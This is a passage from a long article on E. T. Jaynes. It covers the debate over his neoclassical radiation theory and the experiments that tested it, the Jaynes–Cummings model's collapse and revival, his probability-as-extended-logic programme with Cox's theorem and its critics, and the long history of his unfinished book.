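Jaynes and his student Michael Crisp published a neoclassical calculation of the level shift in 1969. Their result was finite from the start because they spread the electron's charge over the size of the atom. Ackerhalt and his co-authors then obtained exactly the same shift from QED by making the same approximations. They showed that it could not be trusted, because the calculation involved frequencies up to about a thousand times the atom's own, where the rotating wave approximation has no justification. Without that approximation, the Jaynes–Crisp shift cancelled between the two levels and left essentially the standard QED result. The cancelled part most resembled a quantity that QED absorbs into the electron's mass. Ackerhalt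 and his co-authors allowed that Jaynes was building a new theory and need not follow QED's procedure, but they said he then had to state whether his shift also contained a part belonging to a free electron.

At the next Rochester meeting, in June 1972, Jaynes and Franken agreed that it was too early to name a winner. Jaynes eventually lost the bet. Cummings remembered him accepting the loss readily, and thought the $50 bet had been good for quantum optics because it provoked so much research.

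### Rubidium, hydrogen and calcium

Hyatt Gibbs of Bell Labs tested the prediction about excited atoms in 1972 by firing 6-nanosecond laser pulses at a beam of rubidium atoms. Such a pulse turns an atom from its ground state towards its excited state through an angle θ, called the pulse area, and gives the excited state a weight of sin²(θ/2). A pulse of area π excites the atom fully, and one of area 2π excites it and returns it to the ground state. In QED the fluorescence after the pulse is proportional to the excited state's weight, so it should peak at π and 3π and nearly vanish at 0, 2π and 4π. In neoclassical theory the emission just after the pulse is proportional to ¼ sin²θ, which is also zero at π.

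Gibbs found fluorescence maxima at π and 3π and minima at 0, 2π and 4π. Jaynes replied that Gibbs had identified a 2π pulse by looking for a fluorescence minimum, and had therefore assumed the theory he was testing. Gibbs answered that he had calibrated the pulses separately, using the fact that a 2π pulse can pass through an absorbing gas without losing energy. Semiclassical theory explains that effect too, so the calibration did not favour QED.

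Jaynes also argued that the atoms had never got far enough from the ground state for the theories to differ. This is hard to reconcile with the minimum at 2π. In both theories, that minimum occurs because the atom is excited and then returns to the ground state. The theories also already differ at half excitation, where the neoclassical atom initially radiates at half the QED rate. According to Physics Today, Gibbs simulated the experiment with the actual pulse shape and losses. QED fitted well, but neoclassical theory fitted poorly even when he let its time-varying frequency shift take any possible value.

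Lamb based his objection on his 1947 experiment with Robert Retherford. They had separated hydrogen atoms in a long-lived excited level, 2s, from atoms in the ground level, 1s. Microwaves then moved the excited atoms to a neighbouring level, 2p, from which they decayed to 1s. Since these atoms had almost no 1s component, their charge clouds should hardly have oscillated at the frequency of the decay from 2p to 1s. Neoclassical theory therefore seemed to predict much less decay than Lamb and Retherford had seen. Jaynes answered that the separation was an inference from conventional theory, not an experimental fact. Lamb replied, correctly, that Jaynes evidently rejected the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics as well as QED.

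The pendulum reply did not answer an objection from John Clauser, a physicist at Berkeley. In *Experimental Limitations to the Validity of Semiclassical Radiation Theories*, Clauser (1971) used an experiment that Carl Kocher and Eugene Commins had already done with calcium. An excited calcium atom can drop to its ground state in two steps, emitting light of a different colour at each. Kocher and Commins put a polarizing filter and a detector on each side of the atoms and counted how often both detectors fired at various angles φ between the filters.

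QED gives a rate proportional to cos²φ, which is zero when the filters are crossed. In a semiclassical theory each flash has its own polarization before it reaches a filter. Suppose the two flashes always share a direction, and that this direction varies at random from atom to atom. Each filter passes the square of the cosine of the angle between itself and the flash. Averaging the product over all directions gives

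¼ + ⅛ cos 2φ,

or 3/8 with the filters parallel and 1/8 with them crossed. The crossed rate is a third of the parallel rate, and Clauser showed that no semiclassical arrangement could bring it lower. For the imperfect filters that Kocher and Commins used, the semiclassical minimum rose to 0.55 and the QED prediction was 0.15. They had measured 0.14 ± 0.02.

Clauser also solved Jaynes's own equations for the two-step decay and found the same limit whatever state the atom started in. His argument assumed only that filters treat classical light in the familiar way and that a detector's chance of firing is proportional to the light's intensity. He later sent light from a two-step decay through beam splitters. A classical flash divides at a beam splitter and can set off detectors on both sides, but the coincidence counts contradicted every theory in which detectors respond in proportion to classical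 intensity. This is stronger evidence than the rubidium experiment because it doesn't depend on how the atoms were prepared.

### Jaynes in 1993

Jaynes never adopted QED. In his 1993 essay he wrote that QED and neoclassical theory each contained some truth and some "intolerable nonsense", and that nobody, least of all himself, had seen how to separate the truth from the nonsense. For him, the worst nonsense in QED was the infinite energy it assigns to empty space. Neoclassical theory had trouble with free particles, and it treated two parts of the electric field as physically different although a change in the observer's motion partly converts one into the other. He still held that photons are not real objects in the field, and that light seems particle-like only when it interacts with matter.

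He thought his theory had one advantage in that it offered a reason for the relation E = hν between a photon's energy and its frequency, which he said physicists had only ever taken from experiment. He suspected that his critics had misapplied neoclassical theory to correlations in the field, and that QED was wrong about some of these correlations. Clauser's calcium figures show a correlation of this kind and agree with QED.

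Milonni wrote that neoclassical theory "turned out not to be so easy to dismiss" on experimental grounds. He also credited it with stimulating work that produced a lasting result. Physicists had long attributed spontaneous emission and the Lamb shift to fluctuations of the field in empty space, and this work showed that the atom's reaction to its own field could describe such effects equally well. Jaynes took this as a hint that the fluctuations are unnecessary, but the equivalence is a result within QED, where the field is still quantized.

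In the same essay he placed "great new hope" in recent experiments by Herbert Walther and others. Walther's group had by then produced some of the best evidence that light in a cavity comes in whole numbers of photons.

### Collapse and revival

The cos² formula assumes an exact number of photons. Ordinary laser light or microwaves from a steady source have no exact number, only a spread around an average n̄. Each possible number n makes the atom oscillate at its own frequency, 2g√(n+1), so the difference W between the probabilities of finding the atom excited and unexcited is a weighted sum:

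W(t) = Σ Pₙ cos(2g√(n+1)t).

Pₙ is the probability of n photons. The oscillations start in phase but soon drift out of phase until they cancel, which physicists call the collapse. In 1965 Cummings found that the collapse takes about 1/(2g), however strong the field. A stronger field has a wider spread of photon numbers, but the oscillation frequencies for neighbouring photon numbers are closer together, and the two effects balance.

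Eberly, N. B. Narozhny and J. J. Sanchez-Mondragon showed in 1980 that the oscillations come back. For large n̄, neighbouring photon numbers have frequencies that differ by about g/√n̄. They are back in step when this difference has built up to one full cycle, at

t = 2π√n̄/g.

With an average of 15 photons, the revival comes at about 24/g, nearly fifty times the collapse time. A classical field of uncertain strength would also produce a collapse, but because its possible strengths would vary continuously, the oscillations would never all come back into step. Knight, Gerry and colleagues (2024), in *The enduring relevance of the Jaynes-Cummings model*, therefore regard the revival as the model's most important prediction. It shows that photons are discrete even in light that otherwise looks classical.

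Revivals are hard to see because a small loss of energy from the cavity destroys them. Gerhard Rempe, Walther and Norbert Klein observed them in 1987 with a one-atom maser. They sent rubidium atoms through a superconducting cavity so sparsely that it seldom held more than one. Each atom's outer electron was in an orbit far from the nucleus, which made the atom respond strongly to even a few microwave photons. They varied the time atoms spent in the cavity by selecting atoms of different speeds, and they counted how many came out still excited. The oscillation died away and then returned. Cummings dates the model's rise to this experiment, as do Larson and Mavrogordatos. Jaynes mentioned Walther's work in 1993 but gave no neoclassical explanation of the revival.

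### Where physicists use the model

The model's mathematics requires only a two-level system and something that oscillates, and neither has to involve light. A trapped ion's vibration can take the place of the field, with a laser coupling it to two of the ion's internal levels. Experimenters have seen collapse and revival in trapped ions too. In superconducting circuits, an artificial atom made from electrical components exchanges microwave photons with a resonator on a chip. This is one of the main designs for quantum computers, and the model describes how the qubit, the computer's basic unit, interacts with the resonator. Larson and Mavrogordatos also discuss the model's use in studying defects in diamond, vibrating mechanical devices and the chemistry of molecules in cavities. Knight and colleagues found no decline in how often physicists cite the 1963 paper.

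In some of these systems the coupling is so strong that the terms Jaynes and Cummings dropped begin to matter. In 1966 Jaynes offered a steak dinner for two to anyone in his department who found an exact solution with those terms included. A colleague had won an earlier dinner within days by solving the neoclassical equations for an atom in an applied field. The second dinner was still unclaimed 26 years later, according to *Ed Jaynes' Steak Dinner Problem II* (Crisp, 1993). Daniel Braak published a solution in 2011.

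## Probability as extended logic and the unfinished book

Jaynes was writing a book on probability by 1954 and was still writing it when he died. In 1956 he lectured at Stanford on a new work by the mathematician George Pólya, who had studied how mathematicians guess at results before they can prove them. According to its preface, Jaynes's *Probability Theory* (2003) grew out of those lectures. The Socony-Mobil Oil Company printed five early lectures as a booklet, in 1956 according to Washington University in St. Louis and in 1958 according to Jaynes.

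Jaynes put the central argument into a paper, *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?*, and submitted it to an engineering journal, the *IRE Transactions on Information Theory*, which rejected it. Stanford's Microwave Laboratory issued it as a report in 1957, but it appeared in print only in 1988. Jaynes argued that the equations of probability theory are the only rules for reasoning from incomplete information that are both consistent and in rough agreement with common sense, and he derived them without mentioning frequencies. He called the paper largely a reaction against the philosophy in William Feller's standard textbook, though he admired Feller's mathematics. In a note, he said he had regarded the frequency theory and Laplace's older theory as equals when he wrote his first 1957 paper on statistical mechanics, but now thought the frequency theory was a special case of Laplace's.

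### The robot

Ordinary logic handles statements that are certainly true or certainly false. If rain always brings clouds, then a clear sky rules out rain, but a cloudy sky proves nothing. Most people would still say that clouds make rain more likely. Probability theory agrees: if A implies B, then P(B | A) = 1, and Bayes' theorem reduces to

P(A | B) = P(A) / P(B),

which is never smaller than P(A). If rain has a probability of 0.3 and clouds 0.6, seeing clouds raises the probability of rain to 0.5. Jaynes called probability theory "extended logic" because it covers such cases and reduces to ordinary logic when every probability is 0 or 1.

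To keep arguments about human psychology out of the way, he imagined designing a robot that reasons. He imposed three requirements on it.

1. It represents degrees of plausibility by real numbers.
2. Its reasoning agrees qualitatively with common sense. If new information makes A more plausible and has no effect on how plausible B is given A, then "A and B" must not become less plausible.
3. It reasons consistently. Every valid route to a conclusion gives the same answer, the robot uses all its relevant evidence, and it assigns equal plausibilities when its states of knowledge are equivalent.

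### Cox's argument

The physicist Richard Cox had shown in 1946 how requirements like these lead to the rules of probability. Write (A | C) for the plausibility of A given C. To judge whether A and B are both true, the robot can judge B first and then judge A on the assumption that B is true, so

(AB | C) = F[(B | C), (A | BC)]

for some function F. Three statements can be combined in two orders, and consistency demands the same answer from both:

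F[F(x, y), z] = F[x, F(y, z)].

This excludes many plausible rules. Suppose F takes the average, and the three numbers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Combining the first two and then the third gives 0.55, but starting with the last two gives 0.4. Taking the smaller of two numbers passes the test, however. To exclude it, Cox's argument requires F to rise whenever either input rises. Jaynes overlooked this in 1990 when he wrote that every rule not equivalent to multiplication becomes inconsistent when applied to more than two statements.

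If F is also continuous, then some relabelling w of the plausibility scale turns it into multiplication:

w(AB | C) = w(B | C) × w(A | BC).

On this scale certainty is 1 and impossibility can be set at 0. The plausibility of "not A" must depend on that of A, through some function S. Negating twice returns the original statement, so S[S(x)] = x. Requiring S to agree with the product rule gives

x S[S(y)/x] = y S[S(x)/y],

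and its solutions have the form S(x) = (1 − xᵐ)^(1/m), with m any positive number. Now define p as wᵐ. The product rule keeps its form, and the rule for negation becomes

p(A | C) + p(not A | C) = 1.

The general sum rule follows from these two:

p(A or B | C) = p(A | C) + p(B | C) − p(AB | C).

Bayes' theorem follows from writing the product rule in both orders. The choice of m makes no difference, since it only relabels the scale.

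### What the proof leaves out

Neither Cox nor Jaynes listed all his assumptions in one place. In *Unofficial Errata and Commentary for E. T. Jaynes's Probability Theory* (2004), Kevin Van Horn checked Jaynes's claim that the mathematician János Aczél had removed the need for S to be differentiable. He could not find the result in the work Jaynes cited, but found a similar one in a book by Jeff Paris.

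The computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a more serious gap. A problem with finitely many statements produces only finitely many combinations of x, y and z, so F has to satisfy the consistency equation only at those points. In 1999 Halpern published a small example that meets Cox's stated conditions but whose numbers no relabelling can turn into probabilities. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption, that the combinations come arbitrarily close to every possible value. Paris had already included such an assumption in his version of the proof.

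Jaynes's defenders can reply that the robot must use the same F for every problem it might meet, including problems with very finely graded plausibilities. This is a reasonable demand on a general-purpose reasoner, and the theorem holds under it. But it gives less reason to reject a different rule that someone uses for one small problem.

A critic can also reject the first requirement. People often cannot say which of two unrelated statements is more plausible, and some rival theories use two numbers, one for the support for a statement and one for the support for its negation. Jaynes speculated that plausibilities might start out only partly comparable and become fully ordered as a mind learned more. In a passage quoted in *David Udell's Shortform*, he concluded that the theory describes "the ideal limiting case of an 'infinitely educated' brain", and added that this might be science fiction.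 This is a weak defence of the requirement, but it does clarify that the robot was a standard for reasoning that real brains could fall short of.

### A machine that makes defective parts

Jaynes's book applies the rules to a factory with eleven machines. Ten of them make one defective part in six, and the other makes one in three. Someone picks a machine at random, so the odds that it is the worse one are 1 to 10, a probability of 1/11.

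A defective part is twice as likely to come from the bad machine (1/3 against 1/6), so each one multiplies the odds by 2. A good part multiplies them by (2/3)/(5/6) = 0.8. After five defective parts and seven good ones the odds are

1/10 × 2⁵ × 0.8⁷ = 0.67,

a probability of 0.40. The order of the parts makes no difference. One more defective part would raise the probability to 0.57. If the machine really is the bad one, it takes about 84 parts on average to reach 99 per cent.

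Jaynes then supposed that part after part was defective. With only two hypotheses, the robot would become ever more certain that it had the one-in-three machine, even though a human inspector would soon stop believing this. So Jaynes added a third hypothesis, with a prior probability of one in a million, that something has gone wrong and 99 per cent of the parts are defective. After ten defective parts in a row, this hypothesis is still less probable than the one-in-three hypothesis, but an eleventh makes it the most probable of the three, at about 0.63.

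He used the same mechanism to explain why reports of telepathy fail to persuade sceptics. Strong data raise the probability of telepathy, but they also raise the probability of fraud or error, which sceptics considered more likely to begin with. Under the theory, one report can also move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose both give a claim a probability of 0.5 before a newspaper asserts it. One thinks the newspaper would print the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, so their probability for the claim rises to 0.75. The other distrusts the newspaper and uses 0.4 and 0.8 instead, so theirs falls to 0.33.

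### When to stop an experiment

Extended logic and orthodox statistics can lead to different conclusions from the same data. In an example from Jaynes, two medical researchers each treat 100 patients and cure 70, but one had planned to stop at 100 and the other to continue until the data showed a cure rate clearly above 60 per cent. Orthodox statisticians analyse the two experiments differently, because their methods depend on what other results each plan could have produced. In Bayes' theorem the data enter only through f⁷⁰(1 − f)³⁰, where f is the true cure rate, so the conclusions are the same for both experiments.

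Jaynes thought it absurd that a researcher's private intentions should affect what the data mean. He also argued that a zealot cannot in practice reach a badly false conclusion just by choosing when to stop collecting data. He was right about strong evidence. If one of two fully specified hypotheses is true, the chance that honestly reported data will ever favour the other by a factor of 100 is at most 1 in 100. But medical trials often rely on weaker evidence. Testing at the usual 5 per cent level after each tenth of the patients raises the chance of a false alarm from 5 to about 19 per cent, so a regulator who wants to limit false alarms has good reason to ask about the stopping plan.

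### The mind projection fallacy

In late 1987, a few years after a sabbatical at St John's College, Cambridge, Jaynes gave the name "mind projection fallacy" to an error that had bothered him since his student days. In *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989), he defined it as mistaking the products of one's own imagination for real properties of nature, or one's own ignorance for indecision in nature. He compared it to a film projector, which makes marks on a small strip of film look like objects moving across a screen.

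The mathematician Mark Kac once wondered why nature should prepare the peculiar probability distribution that Boltzmann's theory of gases seems to require. Jaynes told him that nature prepares states, not distributions, but Kac thought he was joking.

The fallacy leads people to confuse inference with physical influence. Suppose a radiation counter averages two counts a minute. The best estimate for the first five minutes is ten counts. If we then learn that the first ten minutes produced only twelve counts, the best estimate for the first five drops to six, and the average rate no longer enters the calculation. The total gives us better information about the earlier counts, even though the later counts had no effect on them.

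Jaynes's most ambitious example was diffusion. Water molecules knock a dissolved sugar molecule left and right equally often, so its expected velocity seems to be zero, yet sugar spreads from where it is concentrated to where it is not. Jaynes estimated the velocity from the molecule's positions a short time τ before and after the present. Its expected future position is its present one, x. Its past position is different, because it more probably came from a region where there was more sugar. If n is the concentration and σ² the mean squared distance a molecule wanders in time τ, Bayes' theorem puts the most probable past position at

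x + σ² d(ln n)/dx.

Dividing the displacement by 2τ and multiplying by n gives a flow of −(σ²/2τ) dn/dx. This is the known law of diffusion, with the coefficient Einstein had found less directly. The derivation is elegant, but it doesn't require Jaynes's view of probability. Its prior is the actual concentration of sugar, which is a frequency, so a frequentist could do the same calculation.

He thought quantum theory was full of the fallacy, since it treats some events as having no cause when an experiment can show only that nobody found one. Clauser's later experiments make that position harder to hold. They tested John Bell's inequality, which limits how strongly distant measurements can agree if each result has a local cause, and the measured correlations exceed that limit. Hidden causes are still possible, but they require faster-than-light influences or some other large revision, even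 if the probabilities are interpreted as ignorance.

### Bretthorst's spectrum analysis

Jaynes's best practical evidence came from his student Larry Bretthorst, who worked on nuclear magnetic resonance signals. These signals are sums of fading radio waves whose frequencies carry information about a sample's chemistry. Chemists usually found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which shows how strongly each frequency is present. The faster a wave fades, the broader its peak in the transform, and nearby peaks merge.

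Bretthorst wrote down a model of the signal instead. To estimate a frequency ω, he gave the unknown amplitude and phase of the wave their own probabilities and then integrated over them, which removes them from the problem. For one steady wave in noise of known strength σ, the result is close to

p(ω | data) ∝ exp[C(ω)/σ²],

where C(ω) is the squared size of the Fourier transform divided by the number of readings. The exponential turns a broad peak into a very narrow one. With a thousand readings, and noise as large as the wave's amplitude, the uncertainty in ω is about a fortieth of the spacing between frequencies in the ordinary transform. For fading waves, the rate of decay no longer sets the limit on accuracy. Jaynes reported improvements in resolution of orders of magnitude in some cases.

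He was comparing the method with reading peaks off a Fourier transform. An orthodox statistician who fitted the same model by least squares would locate a single frequency about as precisely, so much of the gain came from having a model. Integrating out the amplitudes and phases still helps when there are many frequencies, because it leaves the computer far fewer unknowns to search over. Bretthorst published the method as a book in 1988 and compared it with Fourier analysis in two papers written with chemists. *Articles and Books by G. Larry Bretthorst* lists later applications to rat brains, human lungs and the brain waves of premature babies.

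### Artificial intelligence

Jaynes applied the same standard to artificial intelligence. In 1990 he blamed the field's stagnation on its neglect of Bayesian methods. He mocked "certainty factors", numbers that some programs attached to conclusions, and one program that offered users seven rules for combining them. He predicted that AI would "continue to stumble about" until it recognized its mistake. In 1993 he conceded that neural networks, which learn by adjusting themselves to examples, were highly useful in many applications. But he complained that they gave no indication of how accurate their answers were, and that they only approximated the answer Bayes' theorem would give exactly. He called neural networks, fuzzy sets and much of AI "false starts". He was wrong about neural networks, which became the basis of today's leading AI systems. Developers train these systems by adjusting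 the networks' weights to reduce errors, without the full Bayesian calculation he recommended, which is far too large to carry out for them. His complaint about accuracy has held up better, because networks can still assign high confidence to wrong answers.

### Forty years of drafts

From 1957 to 1970 Jaynes repeated and extended his lectures at universities and research laboratories. By the mid-1970s he had a contract with a publisher and a typescript, *Probability Theory With Applications in Science and Engineering*, that was almost ready to print, though he never wrote its introductory lecture on statistical mechanics. He put the typescript aside and began converting the material for typesetting by computer. Bretthorst learned of the typescript only when he started work on the final book, and he never found out why Jaynes had not published it.

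In 1993 Jaynes wrote that he was "trying desperately" to finish the book. Drafts circulated online, and the "fragmentary edition" of *Probability Theory* (June 1994) outlined 30 chapters and nine appendices. Its two tables of contents gave different titles for the last chapter. He dated his preface July 1996, less than two years before his death.

Jaynes had asked Bretthorst to finish and publish the book. Most of the later chapters, on applications, were missing or incomplete, and earlier ones had gaps that Jaynes had marked "much more coming". If Bretthorst had written the missing material himself, readers could not have told his work from Jaynes's, so he left out the missing chapters and turned many of the smaller gaps into exercises. He also tracked down references that Jaynes had given only as a surname and a date, and dropped a planned set of computer programs because many were lost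 and the rest were too obscure to use.

Cambridge University Press published *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* in 2003, with 22 chapters and three appendices. In the preface, Jaynes still promises a detailed treatment of statistical mechanics, the subject that had established his reputation in this field, but the book has no chapter on it. According to Schneider Lab's *Probability Theory as Extended Logic*, the online version was removed because of Cambridge's copyright.

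### Reviewers and readers

American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference* (2004) called the book a pleasure to read and praised Jaynes's drive to make science less mysterious. The reviewer was surprised at how little space the book gave maximum entropy and found the index skimpy. He also thought the polemics had lost some of their purpose, because younger students of statistics no longer knew there had been a dispute.

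Baierlein (2004), reviewing the book, found Jaynes's derivations far more compelling than the orthodox ones and liked that he compared numerical results instead of philosophies. Baierlein disagreed with only a handful of assertions in more than 600 pages. But he doubted that the book would work as a textbook, because it was too long-winded, or as a reference for busy researchers, because they would have to get through too many preliminaries first. He recommended it to curious graduate students and to professors on sabbatical.

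Jaynes wrote that for any calculation using random numbers there is a better one without them, if somebody thinks hard enough. This claim already looked dated by 2003, when statisticians were doing large Bayesian calculations mainly by random sampling. Random sampling had also done a great deal to spread the methods he championed.

Drafts of the book had a following long before publication, partly outside universities. Its readers included members of the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed future technology, and later of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Yudkowsky sent corrections to Van Horn, as did Philip Dawid, a statistician who had argued with Jaynes in print in 1980. LessWrong members have worked through the book together from the first chapter, and in 2021 they were still discussing whether Halpern had refuted Cox.
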